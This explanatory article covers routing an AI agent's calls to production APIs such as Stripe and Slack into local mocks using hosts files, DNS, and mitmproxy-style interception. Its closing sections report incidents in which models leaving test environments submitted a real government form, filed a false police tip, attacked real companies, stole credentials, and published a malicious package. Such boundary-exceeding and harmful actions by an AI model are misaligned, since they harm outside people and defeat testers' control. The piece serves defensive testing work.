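# Redirecting an AI agent's API calls from live services to local mocks as a safety measure

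## What it means to redirect an agent's calls to a simulated service

Simulation redirection is a way to test an AI agent before it is given access to a live service. The agent sends requests to the same addresses it will use after release, such as a payment company's, but the developer routes them to a simulator, so a mistaken payment, message or deletion affects nobody.

An agent here is a language model running in a loop. The model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, writes that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

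Each action takes the form of a tool call, a structured request in which the model names a program and supplies the values that the program needs. The model does not run the program itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, sets out the usual division of labour: the model emits the request, the developer's code executes it, and that code passes the output back to the model in the next round. The model sees the developer's description of the tool and the result that came back, and never the code in between. This is why substitution can work at all, since anything that returns a suitable result can stand behind the tool. (There are exceptions. Anthropic runs a few tools, web search among them, on its own servers, and a developer cannot redirect calls that never leave them.)

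The tool often contacts another company's service through an API (application programming interface), which is the set of requests the service accepts from other programs and the replies it gives. The tool finds the service by its hostname, the network name of a server. For example, the payment company Stripe has its API at api.stripe.com. This is a production hostname, meaning that it belongs to a live service, because requests sent there can move real money.

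Redirection means sending a call addressed to a production hostname to another server without changing the caller. The agent's instructions, its tools and the address in its request stay as they will be at release. Network settings or an intermediary program divert the request to a mock, which is any program that answers in place of the real service. The mock returns the kind of reply the real service would give, the agent carries on with its task, and the developer reads the mock's records to see what the agent tried to do.

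### A $40 refund, and why not to practise it live

Take an agent that answers customers of an online shop. A customer paid $120 for an order, one item arrived broken, and the agent has instructions to refund $40. If the shop uses Stripe, the correct request amounts to this:

```
POST https://api.stripe.com/v1/refunds
payment_intent = [ID of the $120 payment]
amount = 4000
```

The amount is 4000 because the API counts in cents, so an agent that writes 40 refunds 40 cents. According to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, a request with no amount refunds the whole payment, so an agent that leaves out the last line refunds $120. An agent can also send the correct request, miss the reply, and send it again. According to Stripe's *Create a refund*, partial refunds can repeat until the whole charge has been refunded, so the second request brings the total to $80, the third brings it to $120,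 and the fourth produces an error.

The agent can't undo any of this. According to Stripe's *List all refunds*, the API can cancel a refund only if its status is "requires_action", which occurs only with payment methods that require further action from the customer. A person can cancel some card refunds through Stripe's web dashboard, but only for a short time. After that, the shop would presumably have to ask the customer to return the money.

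One mistake of this kind costs little, but testing multiplies the cost because a language model may act differently each time, so a developer has to run the same scenario repeatedly. In Microsoft's *How to test agent skills without hitting real APIs* (2026), Waldek Mastykarz gives a modest example in which 50 scenarios, 3 models and 5 repetitions produce at least 750 API calls in a session. If each call correctly issued a $40 refund on a live account, the session would cost $30,000, and any incorrect refunds would add to that.

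Live testing also makes the results less reliable. Every run that updates or deletes a record changes the starting point of the next. After one correct refund, only $80 of the charge is left, so the second run is a different test. Mastykarz adds that colleagues may be writing to the same service, so a score can fall because somebody edited a record, even if the agent hasn't got worse.

In *ClawsBench*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) used mock versions of Gmail, Slack and three other office services to measure how often agents take harmful actions. They tested agents running on six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Even with the fullest instructions, the agents had unsafe action rates of 7% to 33%. The unsafe actions included forwarding confidential data and deleting protected emails. These rates are high enough to make running such tests on real mailboxes unwise, but they are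 not estimates of how often an office assistant goes wrong on an ordinary day, since 24 of the 44 tasks deliberately contained a way to do damage.

Redirecting lets a developer test an agent without editing its settings to call a test server on the same machine. Mastykarz argues that this matters for agents that work from a skill, a file of written instructions that may include the API's address. Because the model reads that file, replacing the company's address with a local one changes the text the model reasons from, and the developer is no longer testing the version that customers will get. He doesn't measure how much difference this makes, and for many agents it may make none, because the model never sees an address that is inside the tool's code. In both cases, redirecting also means that nobody has to remember to change the setting back after the test.

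### Three other ways to test the same agent

The simplest alternative is to replace the tool inside the agent's program. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a small example in which a Python test swaps the function that contacts a search service for a stand-in that returns a fixed reply. *Environment simulation for evaluations*, from the documentation of Google's Agent Development Kit, describes a more elaborate version that makes the substitution after the model emits its tool call and before the tool's code runs. A developer can make a tool named "charge_payment" return the error "Payment declined." and watch what the agent does next, without any network setup.

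Replacing the whole tool with a simulation leaves the tool's own code untested. Suppose the model asks for a refund of 40 dollars, and the shop's code should convert the amount to 4,000 cents before contacting Stripe but sends 40 instead. A replaced tool reports success anyway, and the first real customer gets 40 cents. With redirection, the faulty code runs and the mock records a request for 40 cents, so the developer can find the mistake. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), which describes a simulator for customer-service agents that answers at the tool call, explicitly leaves the testing of tools to other methods. How much goes untested depends on where the developer substitutes the simulation. In the Python example, the developer replaces the function that the tool uses to contact the search service, so most of the tool's own logic still runs.

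Some agents have no fixed tool to replace. The agents that Li and colleagues tested typed commands into a terminal and could write a new API request each time. Redirection suits them better than replacing a tool, because it acts on a request's destination, regardless of which code sent it.

A second alternative is the provider's test mode, a version of the service that the provider runs for testing and that developers reach with test credentials. Stripe's *Testing use cases* describes one in detail. A request made with a test key creates simulated payments and refunds without involving any bank or card network. Test mode is probably better evidence of whether Stripe would accept a given refund request than any mock the developer could write, since Stripe wrote both the test mode and the live service.

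A payment provider's test mode has gaps. Stripe sends customers no email by default in its test environments, so the developer will not see the message that a real refund might trigger, and the set of events that Stripe can simulate varies by product. Stripe's key determines whether a request is live, so if someone leaves a live key in the agent's settings, the same request moves real money. Other providers separate the two environments by address. Paddle, another payment company, uses api.paddle.com for live traffic and sandbox-api.paddle.com for tests, so the developer has to change both the credentials and the address before release. A test mode also covers only one provider. A customer-service agent probably also reads an order database and sends emails, and each of those services needs a safe version too, even if its owner doesn't offer one.

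Lastly, the developer could run the agent live under a spending limit, say $50 per refund. The service would behave realistically because it is real. But the limit only restricts the size of each refund, so it would block a mistaken $120 refund but allow three mistaken $40 refunds. It also wouldn't stop the agent from emailing the wrong customer or deleting a record. The developer still wouldn't know what the agent would do beyond the limit, or in situations too harmful to stage with real people, such as a fraudster asking for someone else's money. Stripe's terms also prohibit testing in live mode with real payment details.

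Redirection leaves a large gap in testing because it doesn't exercise the real service. A mock of Stripe behaves the way its maker thought Stripe behaves, and where the maker was wrong, the test is wrong too. Engineers call the closeness of this match fidelity. A provider's own test mode has high fidelity, but it is weak at simulating many services at once, producing failures on demand, and testing an agent in its release configuration. Redirection does these well, so a developer who can use both methods has good reason to.

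### Origins and names

Programmers were replacing real components with pretend ones long before language models. Oracle's *Mock Objects* credits the mock object to Tim Mackinnon, Steve Freeman and Philip Craig, who presented it at the XP2000 conference as a way to test one piece of code without the slow or expensive pieces it relies on. Gerard Meszaros later introduced the general term "test double" for any pretend object that replaces a real one in a test, according to Coding Horror's *Test Doubles*, which cites the software writer Martin Fowler. Fowler's *Mocks Aren't Stubs* (2007) strictly defines a mock as one kind of double, suited to checking which calls a program made, but people now commonly use "mock" for any stand-in for a service.

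Those early doubles ran inside the program under test. Service virtualisation, which grew out of commercial testing tools from about 2002, moved the double onto the network, where a separate program answered requests in place of a service that was unfinished, costly to call, or run by another company. Redirecting an agent's calls is much the same technique. But while a conventional program sends the requests its programmer wrote, an agent may send any request its tools allow, including ones the mock's maker never thought of.

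One early response to that difficulty was to have a second language model write the replies. ToolEmu, from 2023, did this for 311 tools across 144 test tasks, according to Li and colleagues. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024) used an emulator of this kind in *Breaking Agents*. A template for each tool specifies the format of the input and the expected output, and when the agent calls the tool, the second model reads the call and writes a reply to fit. They used an emulator because many APIs required business subscriptions and simulating several parties required several accounts. They also noted that an agent that transfers money in the emulator might not be able to do so in reality, because the bank would likely demand further authorisation that the emulator leaves out. This error leads to false alarms, which are safer than missed risks, but a language model's invented replies may not always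 err in that direction.

By 2026, testing agents against simulated services had become standard advice. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends doing this before granting agents real tools, and gives deleting records and transferring money as examples of actions to look for.

"Simulation redirection" is a descriptive label, not an established term. Practitioners use the term "tool mocking", usually for replacing the tool inside the program, and Google's kit calls its version of that "environment simulation". Microsoft describes API emulation by proxy, which is redirection in the strict sense. StrongDM, which makes access-control software, prefers "digital twin". According to its *Digital Twin Universe*, StrongDM's engineers built behavioural clones of Okta, Jira, Slack and three Google services, and compared them with the originals until they stopped finding differences.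 Willison, who saw a demonstration, wrote in February 2026 that the twins impressed him more than anything else in it. Smaller stand-ins are available ready-made, such as skills.sh's *Stripe API Emulator*, which runs on the developer's machine and keeps its simulated customers and charges in memory.

A digital twin is a simulated server that receives an agent's calls, and redirection is how the calls get there. Either can be used without the other. A developer can build a realistic twin and reach it by editing the agent's settings, or can leave the agent unchanged and redirect its calls to a mock that gives every refund request the same one-line reply.

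## How a call to a production hostname reaches a local mock

When the shop's agent decides to refund $40, its tool calls https://api.stripe.com/v1/refunds. The computer running the tool has to look up the hostname, open a connection, check a certificate and send the request. A developer can divert the call at more than one of these steps, and the choice of step determines which calls are diverted and what the calling program (the client) can detect.

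### The refund request, step by step

The client first needs a numerical address, because networks don't route traffic by name. It normally gets one from the operating system, which checks a local list called the hosts file and then queries the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names. The simplest redirection changes the address the client receives. If the hosts file contains the line `127.0.0.1 api.stripe.com`, the client gets 127.0.0.1, the address every machine uses for itself. A client could check the address and find that it isn't Stripe's, but ordinary HTTP libraries connect to whatever address they get.

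Next, the client opens a connection to that address on port 443, the usual port for HTTPS. A port number identifies which program on a machine should receive the traffic, so the mock has to be listening on 443. stripe-mock, Stripe's own imitation of its API, listens for HTTPS on port 12112 unless the developer specifies another. If the developer changed only the hosts file, the client would reach the right machine but report a refused connection, because no program would be listening on port 443.

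If the developer fixes the port, the client next tries to set up an encrypted connection using a protocol called TLS, because HTTPS is HTTP inside such a connection. The client names the host it wants, and the server presents a certificate, a signed statement tying a hostname to a cryptographic key. The client checks that the certificate covers api.stripe.com, that an authority on its trusted list signed it, and that the server holds the matching private key. If any check fails, the client drops the connection without sending the refund request.

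Changing the address alone fails at this step. The mock could present a copy of Stripe's certificate, which is public, but it doesn't have Stripe's private key. The developer could make a new certificate for api.stripe.com, but no public authority should sign it for someone who doesn't control Stripe's domain. Certificates exist to prevent this kind of substitution, whether the server belongs to a tester or a thief.

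Testers can get around this by creating a private certificate authority and adding it to the test machine's trusted list. mitmproxy, a free program for intercepting web traffic, automates most of the work. It creates a certificate authority on its first run, then signs a certificate for each hostname as clients connect. Once the machine trusts that authority, the client's certificate checks succeed. The client could still detect the substitution by checking the certificate's issuer, but few programs do so.

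Trusting a private authority is risky because anyone who obtains its private key can impersonate any website to the machine. It is therefore safer to install the authority in a disposable container than on a laptop that someone also uses for banking. mitmproxy's *About Certificates* explains that each installation generates its own authority so that one user of the program can't intercept another's traffic.

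After the certificate check, the client sends the request. According to Stripe's *API Reference*, the API accepts form-encoded bodies, which are plain pairs such as `amount=4000`. Redirection doesn't need to alter them. The mock decrypts the request, including the secret API key, so if the key is live, the mock's logs need as much protection as the key itself.

Finally, the client reads the reply. Stripe returns a numerical status code and a body in JSON, a text format made of named fields, and the mock has to do the same. The client can detect the most differences from Stripe at this step, because the mock has to produce the reply itself. If the mock leaves out a field that the shop's code uses, the code may crash, and the agent will see an error that the real service wouldn't have caused.

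### How a proxy changes the order

A proxy is a program that makes web requests on a client's behalf. With one in place, the client doesn't look up api.stripe.com at all. It connects to the proxy and sends this line:

```
CONNECT api.stripe.com:443 HTTP/1.1
```

An ordinary proxy would open a connection to Stripe and relay encrypted data that it can't read. As mitmproxy's documentation describes, the interception program replies "200 Connection Established" as if it had opened that connection, then carries out the TLS exchange itself with a certificate it has just made. It can then read the request and send it anywhere, including to a mock on port 12112, so using a proxy also solves the port problem.

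By default, however, mitmproxy pauses this exchange with the client while it connects to the real server to copy the names on its certificate. The refund request doesn't travel over that connection, so no money moves. But the test machine still contacts Stripe unless the developer turns off the `upstream_cert` option.

### Programs with their own list of authorities

Adding the private authority to the operating system's trusted list isn't always enough, because some programs ignore that list. In *Can connect to URL with curl but not with requests*, a question on Python's discussion forum, a user added a certificate to a Linux system and found that curl, a command-line tool for web requests, then connected successfully. Two popular Python libraries, Requests and httpx, still rejected the same server. Requests normally uses a list of authorities that comes in a separate Python package, so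 a change to the system's list has no effect on it. According to Requests' *SSL Cert Verification*, a developer can point the library to a different list with the environment variable `REQUESTS_CA_BUNDLE`. (Environment variables are named settings that a program inherits when it starts.)

Payment libraries can have the same problem. At least one older version of Stripe's Ruby library came with its own file of certificate authorities and used it by default. A developer testing the refund tool with that version would have to change the library's `ca_bundle_path` setting, so the test configuration would differ slightly from the release configuration.

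These failures stop the client before it sends the refund, but some fixes for them are dangerous. A programmer using Requests can get the test running by turning off certificate checks with `verify=False`. If that line is still there at release, the live agent will send its payment key to any server that impersonates Stripe. An agent that writes its own commands might also turn the checks off when it gets a certificate error, and a developer reading the logs could then count this as unsafe behaviour even though the test set-up prompted it.

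### Where to intercept the call

The table compares six places where a developer can put the substitution.

| Interception point | What it catches | What it misses | Does the agent's code change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts file | Calls to each listed hostname from any program that uses the system's name lookup | Unlisted hostnames (the file has no wildcards); programs with their own lookup; calls to a numerical address | No |
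| Private DNS server | The same calls from every machine or container that uses the server, for whole domains if needed | Programs that query a different DNS server; calls to a numerical address | No |
| HTTP proxy named in environment variables | Web requests to any hostname from programs that read the variables | Programs that ignore the variables; most traffic other than web requests | No, but its environment does |
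| Transparent proxy | Connections on the chosen ports, whatever the program's settings | Other ports; HTTP/3 unless the developer blocks it; containers that the routing rules don't cover | No |
| Changed base URL in the client library | Requests that the library sends to that address | The library's other addresses; requests that don't use the library | Yes, or its settings do |
| Tool-call layer | Calls to each tool that the developer has listed | Unlisted tools; faults in the tool's own code | The agent's logic doesn't, but the developer attaches a hook |

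The hosts file is the easiest to edit, but an entry for api.stripe.com sends every program on the machine that calls Stripe to the mock. NectoProxy's *DNS Mapping*, the documentation for a debugging proxy, recommends keeping the list of substitutions inside the proxy instead, so that it affects only traffic passing through the proxy. The client still uses the name api.stripe.com, and the proxy still presents a certificate for that name. NectoProxy's mapping changes only the IP address, so the mock still has to listen on port 443 unless the developer adds a separate rule.

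A private DNS server is more useful when the agent runs on several machines, or when a service uses many hostnames. One rule could cover every name ending in stripe.com, including the API's and any the developer had forgotten. mitmproxy's *Proxy Modes* describes a DNS server that a developer can program to do this. The certificate problem remains, because a DNS server can only change the address.

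Proxy variables are probably the most convenient choice for a containerised agent. The developer sets `HTTPS_PROXY` once, and every program that reads it sends its web requests through the proxy, whatever the hostname. Programs that ignore it bypass the proxy. A transparent proxy doesn't depend on the variable, because the traffic is diverted in the network. In Freestyle's *How to Inspect Sandbox Traffic with mitmproxy*, the sandbox (an isolated machine for running untrusted code) has no proxy variables. Its traffic goes through another machine, where firewall rules divert ports 80 and 443 to mitmproxy. Freestyle also blocks UDP port 443, which the newer HTTP/3 protocol uses, so that clients fall back to a form of HTTPS that the proxy can read.

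Transparent interception has broad coverage, but it needs careful setup when the agent runs in a container. On Linux, firewall rules for a machine's own traffic don't apply to traffic it forwards from a container, so rules that work when a developer tests them from the host can still miss the agent's calls. mitmproxy's "local capture" mode intercepts a chosen program by name, but on Linux it fails for containers unless they share the host's network.

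Changing the base URL in the client library avoids the need for certificates, because the new address can be plain HTTP on the same machine. This isn't strictly redirection, and it can be incomplete. Stripe's Ruby library has separate settings for the main API, file uploads and Connect, Stripe's service for platforms that pay other businesses. If a developer changes only `api_base`, refunds go to the mock, but file uploads, such as evidence in a payment dispute, still go to Stripe.

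Intercepting the tool call also avoids certificates, because it happens before any network request. In Google's ADK, the simulator checks each call against a list of tools. For a listed tool, it looks for a prepared error or reply that fits the call. If there isn't one, a language model writes it, provided the developer has chosen that option. According to ADK's documentation, a tool that isn't on the list runs for real, and the listed name must match the tool's registered name exactly. If the developer lists "refund_payment" and the tool's name is "refund_payments", the simulator won't intercept the call.

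For an agent that can write its own commands, the best of these methods is probably a transparent proxy, or proxy variables on a machine that blocks all other outgoing traffic. For an agent with three fixed tools, intercepting the tool calls may be enough, provided the tools themselves are tested separately.

### Microsoft Dev Proxy

Dev Proxy, Microsoft's version of the proxy method, is the tool Mastykarz recommends for testing skills. It combines the proxy and the mock in one program, so the developer doesn't have to write a server. In his example for an imaginary product catalogue, a short JSON file specifies the production address, the file that holds the starting data, and four actions: list all products, fetch one, update one and delete one. Dev Proxy answers matching requests from the data file. Microsoft says the data resets on every run, so a deleted product is back for the next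 test.

By default, Dev Proxy registers itself as the system proxy, so all web traffic on the machine flows through it. It intercepts only requests that match a pattern in a list named `urlsToWatch`. According to Microsoft's troubleshooting guide, a pattern without a wildcard matches only the exact address. If a developer enters `https://api.stripe.com` instead of `https://api.stripe.com/*`, the refund request to `https://api.stripe.com/v1/refunds` doesn't match and goes to Stripe.

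A set of four actions on a data file suits a product catalogue better than a payment service, where a refund has to reduce the amount still refundable on the original charge. For a more elaborate mock, Dev Proxy can pass requests on. Microsoft documents a plugin that rewrites addresses by pattern, and a rule of this form should send Stripe's traffic to a copy of stripe-mock on the same machine:

```
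"in":  { "url": "^https://api\\.stripe\\.com/(.*)" },
"out": { "url": "http://localhost:12111/$1" }
```

A machine-wide proxy can disrupt programs other than the agent. Microsoft lists Outlook and WhatsApp among the programs that can lose their connection when Dev Proxy starts because they reject its certificate, even if it isn't configured to watch their addresses. The developer can turn off the system-wide registration by setting `asSystemProxy` to false, which Microsoft also suggests for running several copies of Dev Proxy at once. The developer then has to direct the agent's traffic to the right copy, usually with proxy variables.

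### Amplifier's Digital Twin Universe

Amplifier, an AI agent project on Microsoft's GitHub account, provides a fuller example. Its Digital Twin Universe is separate from StrongDM's set of cloned services of the same name. Amplifier's version builds a disposable Linux machine, installs an application there as a new user would, and redirects the application's calls to mocks. The project's weekly recap for the start of April 2026 labels it alpha software, an early version with no promise of stability.

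Amplifier's *Mock Services* (2026) works through the case of a Slack bot, a program that reads and answers messages in the workplace chat service Slack. Testing it on the real service requires an account, a workspace, a registered app and access tokens, and Slack limits how often a program can call it. The team therefore wrote a mock of Slack, with a manifest (a short description file) whose main lines are these:

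```
name: slack
runtime:
  port: 3000
domains:
  - api.slack.com
  - slack.com
```

The `domains` list tells the system which hostnames the mock should answer for. A second file, the profile, describes the test machine: the version of Linux, the mocks to attach, the real services that should stay reachable, and the commands that install and start the bot. On launch, the system downloads the mock, builds it and runs it in a separate container beside the bot's. Inside the bot's container it then does the following:

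1. It installs mitmproxy.
2. It generates an add-on for mitmproxy that maps both Slack hostnames to port 3000 on the mock's container.
3. It adds mitmproxy's certificate authority to the container's trusted list.
4. It sets `HTTP_PROXY` and `HTTPS_PROXY` to `http://localhost:8080`, where mitmproxy is listening.

To post a message, the bot sends mitmproxy a CONNECT request for the Slack hostname, accepts the certificate that mitmproxy has just made, and sends the message. The add-on finds the hostname in its map and passes the message to the mock.

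These four steps are those of an HTTP proxy with a built-in hostname map, much like NectoProxy's. Amplifier calls this "DNS rewriting", although none of the steps changes a name lookup. When David Koleczek presented the project's first phase in March 2026, he described its method as "mitmproxy-based redirection" and listed DNS rewriting as future work. The April version provides what he wanted from DNS rewriting, mocks that answer at the real services' hostnames, which may explain the name.

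The difference matters when a program ignores the proxy variables. If the system really changed DNS, that program would still get the mock's address. With the steps above, it gets Slack's real address, and the sample profile allows external connections, so the call would probably reach Slack. The certificate step has a similar weakness because it updates only the system's trusted list. A bot that used Python's Requests library would also need the variable that points the library to the new certificate authority.

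Slack needs an extra step because a bot often has to receive messages at any moment. One way to do this is through a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so that either side can send data. The bot gets the WebSocket's address by calling an endpoint (one of the operations an API offers) named `apps.connections.open`. Amplifier's mock replies with `ws://localhost:3000/ws`, but "localhost" here refers to the bot's own container, where the mock isn't running. So mitmproxy changes the address in the reply to `wss://api.slack.com/ws`, where "wss" indicates an encrypted WebSocket. The bot connects to that Slack address, and the proxy sends the connection to the mock too.

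The mock has 822 lines of Python and covers 11 endpoints, including those for posting and editing a message, adding a reaction, reading a channel's history and looking up a user. This is a small part of Slack's API, which is reasonable for one bot with known needs but not for an agent that can call any Slack endpoint. Separate control addresses let the developer create users and channels, send messages as those users, and inspect the mock's stored state. In one demonstration, four simulated workspaces ran at once, each with its own bot, users and conversations. A single hosts file could not have supported this, because its mapping for api.slack.com applies to the whole machine.

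The bot's calls to its language model go to Anthropic's real API with a real key, because the agent can't run without a model. Most tests of this kind therefore can't cut the machine off from the internet completely. The proxy variables also apply to the model calls unless the developer exempts them, so the library that makes those calls has to accept mitmproxy's certificate too.

Amplifier's catalogue contained only a Slack mock in April 2026, and mocks of payment services were still planned. The project's slides show through examples that an unmodified bot can run against a mock at Slack's hostnames, but they don't measure how often a call gets past the redirection.

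### Traffic that a simple redirection leaves out

Many services also send their own requests, called webhooks, to report events. Stripe can notify the shop when a refund succeeds or fails, which for some payment methods happens days after the request. Redirecting outgoing calls doesn't produce these messages, so the mock has to send them to the address where the shop's system listens and sign them with a secret that the system will accept. If it doesn't, an agent that waits for confirmation before emailing the customer will wait indefinitely, and the developer may blame the agent. mitmproxy's local capture handles only outgoing connections, and the mitmproxy project recommends a separate proxy in front of the receiving system for incoming ones. Amplifier's bot avoids the problem because it opens the WebSocket itself, so Slack's messages arrive over a connection that the proxy already controls.

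Links inside replies are easier to overlook. A realistic mock of Stripe might include a link to a payment receipt, which the real service hosts at pay.stripe.com rather than api.stripe.com. If the developer has redirected only the API's hostname and the agent follows the link, the request goes to the live site. Opening a receipt is harmless, but opening a link that confirms or cancels something may not be. The same can happen when a server replies with a redirect, an instruction to try another address. Mitmproxy's reverse proxy mode, in which the proxy stands in for a single server, doesn't rewrite full web addresses in a page or in a redirect. The developer can edit the links on the way back, as Amplifier does with the WebSocket address, or redirect every hostname that appears in the mock's replies. Redirecting the hostnames seems safer, because the agent may remember or guess an address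 that no reply contained.

Some programs refuse the proxy's certificate even when the machine trusts the authority that issued it. These programs use certificate pinning, so they accept only certificates or authorities named in advance. Outlook and WhatsApp lose their connection under Dev Proxy for this reason. According to mitmproxy, the options are to modify the program or to exempt its hostnames from interception. Modifying the program gives up the main advantage of redirection, and exempting a hostname sends its traffic to the real service. Pinning is more common in phone and desktop apps than in the server libraries that most agents use, so it mainly affects agents that operate such apps.

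A few services check the client's certificate as well as presenting their own. mitmproxy can request a certificate from the client but does not verify it, so an agent with the wrong certificate would pass the test and fail on the live service.

The most dangerous failure is a program that ignores the proxy settings, because its calls reach the live service without producing an error. *Configure proxy for .NET 4.x apps* describes how programs written for version 4 of .NET, Microsoft's software framework, bypassed an earlier Microsoft proxy until the developer configured a separate Windows setting. Newer .NET programs follow the system's proxy settings without any changes, according to Microsoft's *Use Dev Proxy with .NET applications*, so two tools belonging to the same agent could behave differently on the same machine. If the refund tool were the older one, Stripe would receive a valid request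 with a valid certificate exchange, and the agent would get a normal reply. The only sign in the test would be a refund missing from the mock's records.

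## What happens to calls that the redirection misses

When a refund is missing from the mock's records, the agent either never issued it or issued it to a real customer. The mock logs only the calls that reach it, so its records can't show which happened.

Redirection is a routing rule that changes the destination of only the calls that match it. A call that doesn't match goes wherever it would have gone without the redirection. Only a separate rule that blocks traffic can stop it, and somebody has to add that rule to the test machine.

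The simplest miss is a hostname that nobody mapped. Suppose the shop's agent issues refunds through Stripe and then emails the customer through another company's API. The developer has redirected api.stripe.com but forgotten the email company. In the test, the agent requests a $40 refund, the mock reports success, and the agent sends a real email saying that the money is on its way. If the developer filled the test database with a copy of the shop's orders, that email goes to a real customer, who will expect a refund that was never issued.

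A mock, or the program that redirects calls to it, can also crash, and what happens then depends on where the developer intercepts the call. With a hosts file, the client reports a refused connection if the mock is down, so no money moves. A private DNS server is less safe because many machines also have a backup DNS server, and if the private one stops responding, the client may get Stripe's real address from the backup. If the developer uses a proxy and it crashes, a client that obeys the proxy variables can't connect to anything. If the proxy is running but the mock behind it isn't, the proxy's settings determine whether the client gets an error or a connection to Stripe.

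A crash in a mock can also cause the shop's own code to make a live call. Some businesses switch to a second email provider when the first is down. If the developer has redirected only the first provider to a mock, a crash in that mock makes the code switch to the second, and the test starts sending real messages partway through.

### Pass-through and failing closed

When a call has no working mock, a developer can either let it through to the real service (pass-through) or block it so that the agent gets an error (failing closed). The table shows how each option affects the refund test.

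| Fault | With pass-through | Failing closed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody mapped the email company's hostname | The customer gets a real email about a simulated refund | The agent gets an error, and the log shows which hostname needs a mock |
| The mock of Stripe has crashed | The refund request goes to Stripe and, with a live key, moves $40 | The agent gets an error and no money moves |
| The mock has no endpoint for cancelling a refund | Stripe receives a request about a refund that exists only in the mock, and rejects it | The agent gets an error, and the log shows which endpoint is missing |
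| The agent guesses a web address | Whoever owns that address receives the request | The request never leaves the test |

With pass-through, the third row is the least dangerous case but probably the most confusing. Stripe would return a real, well-formed error, so a developer reading the log could conclude that the agent had invented a refund number.

General-purpose proxies usually pass unmatched calls through, because people mostly use them to watch traffic, and a proxy that blocked every unfamiliar site would be no good for that. Dev Proxy does this with any address outside its list, and ADK does much the same at the tool level by running unlisted tools for real. Pass-through can also be a reasonable choice because the agent has to reach its language model, its software may have to install packages, and each service left live is one less mock to write. Amplifier's sample profile takes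 this approach by allowing external connections.

For an agent that can move money, the better default is to fail closed, which means blocking any call the redirection misses, with exceptions for particular hostnames. The model's API needs an exception, but package downloads don't if the developer installs everything before closing the network.

It is hard to reliably block only the requests that change something while letting the agent read from live services, because even opening a link can confirm an order. Reading alone can also be a problem. Search Engine Journal describes two cases from 2026 in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model, only by reading data, obtained public data that government bodies normally charge for. One happened during an evaluation and the other while a researcher at the company was using the model.

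A drawback of failing closed is that the agent gets an error the real service wouldn't have produced. A refund agent with three fixed tools will probably retry a few times and give up, but an agent that writes its own commands has more options. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) warns that when a target is offline or a task is impossible, agents often look for another way to finish, which makes them more likely to act outside the test's intended limits. A blocked call should therefore end the run. If the agent continues, the developer learns how it behaves when tools fail, which isn't what the test was meant to measure.

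### When the practice copy fails

A report that Anthropic published on 9 October 2026 includes a case in which a mock failed and the model reached the live service. According to Search Engine Journal, an unreleased research model had a practice copy of a government form to work on. The copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, and the model ended up submitting the real form. The practice copy protected the agency only while the model was using it, because the model could still access the live form.

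Anthropic has not named the website. UA.News' *Claude sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip* cites a New York Times report, based on anonymous sources, that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department form and that nobody processed them. This may or may not be the same case.

The same Anthropic report describes a test with no mock. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, was making up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then performing them. One page was about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model submitted a tip saying it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page, although the page didn't describe a suspect. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that the model was producing example content and wasn't trying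 to deceive anyone, but says further analysis may change this view.

The only safeguard against the model contacting the police was a written list of prohibitions. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the report's list, under which Claude was never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. The list didn't mention forms. Its writer presumably considered the ways a web page can do damage and missed one, much as a developer redirecting API calls can miss a hostname.

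Claude's false crime tip did little harm. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), the police found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it to them. But Anthropic didn't notice the tip for 72 days, until 28 September, and told the police on 7 October. The department called the delay "unacceptable".

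Some coverage, including the UA.News article, merges the Philadelphia case with another in which Haiku 4.5 was instructed to stop before the final submission. In that evaluation, the model still submitted forms several times because it mistakenly expected one more confirmation page. Its instructions covered the situation exactly, whereas those in the Philadelphia case had a gap. On a mock, the mistaken submissions would have been a useful test result, showing that the model misjudges which click submits the form.

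Anthropic considers the October cases much less serious than the ones it disclosed in the summer, and that seems right. But the October cases are closer to the refund agent's situation, because they involved ordinary web pages and nobody had asked the models to attack anything.

### Fictional companies with real addresses

The summer cases came from cybersecurity tests. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to break into a simulated company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Testers often switch off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure what the model can do.

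On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of those runs, which made up three incidents, a model had broken into an outside organisation's real systems. All three incidents involved test environments built by Irregular, a security company. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

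In the most serious incident, Irregular had invented a company whose name matched the domain name of a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one online, and attacked it in four runs. It took passwords and other credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. The attack required both the shared name and an open network connection, and the model might never have looked for another target if the simulated one had been working.

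Another of the three incidents also began with an unreachable target. An internal research model that couldn't find its fictional company scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet and broke into one of them. It stopped when it concluded that the system was real. (What the models believed about their surroundings is a separate question from whether the calls should have been able to leave.)

In the remaining incident, the trouble came from an invented package name rather than an invented hostname. The exercise included a made-up company's setup instructions, which told staff to install a software package from PyPI, Python's public package registry. The package didn't exist, so anyone could take the name. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package under that name on the real registry. It stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company whose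 credentials the model then used.

In a post of 4 August, OpenAI (2026) reported a case very like the first. Irregular had told OpenAI on 29 July that a fictional target's name matched a real domain in a test meant to be offline. An OpenAI model exploited a weakness in the real website, then found and used credentials to operate it. Irregular had found no effects beyond that site's own data, but its audit was still under way. The post doesn't give the number of runs reviewed.

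The two companies' cases came from the same testing environment, so a single misconfiguration may account for both. They aren't independent evidence that such accidents are common, but they do show that one mistake can affect several developers who rely on the same supplier.

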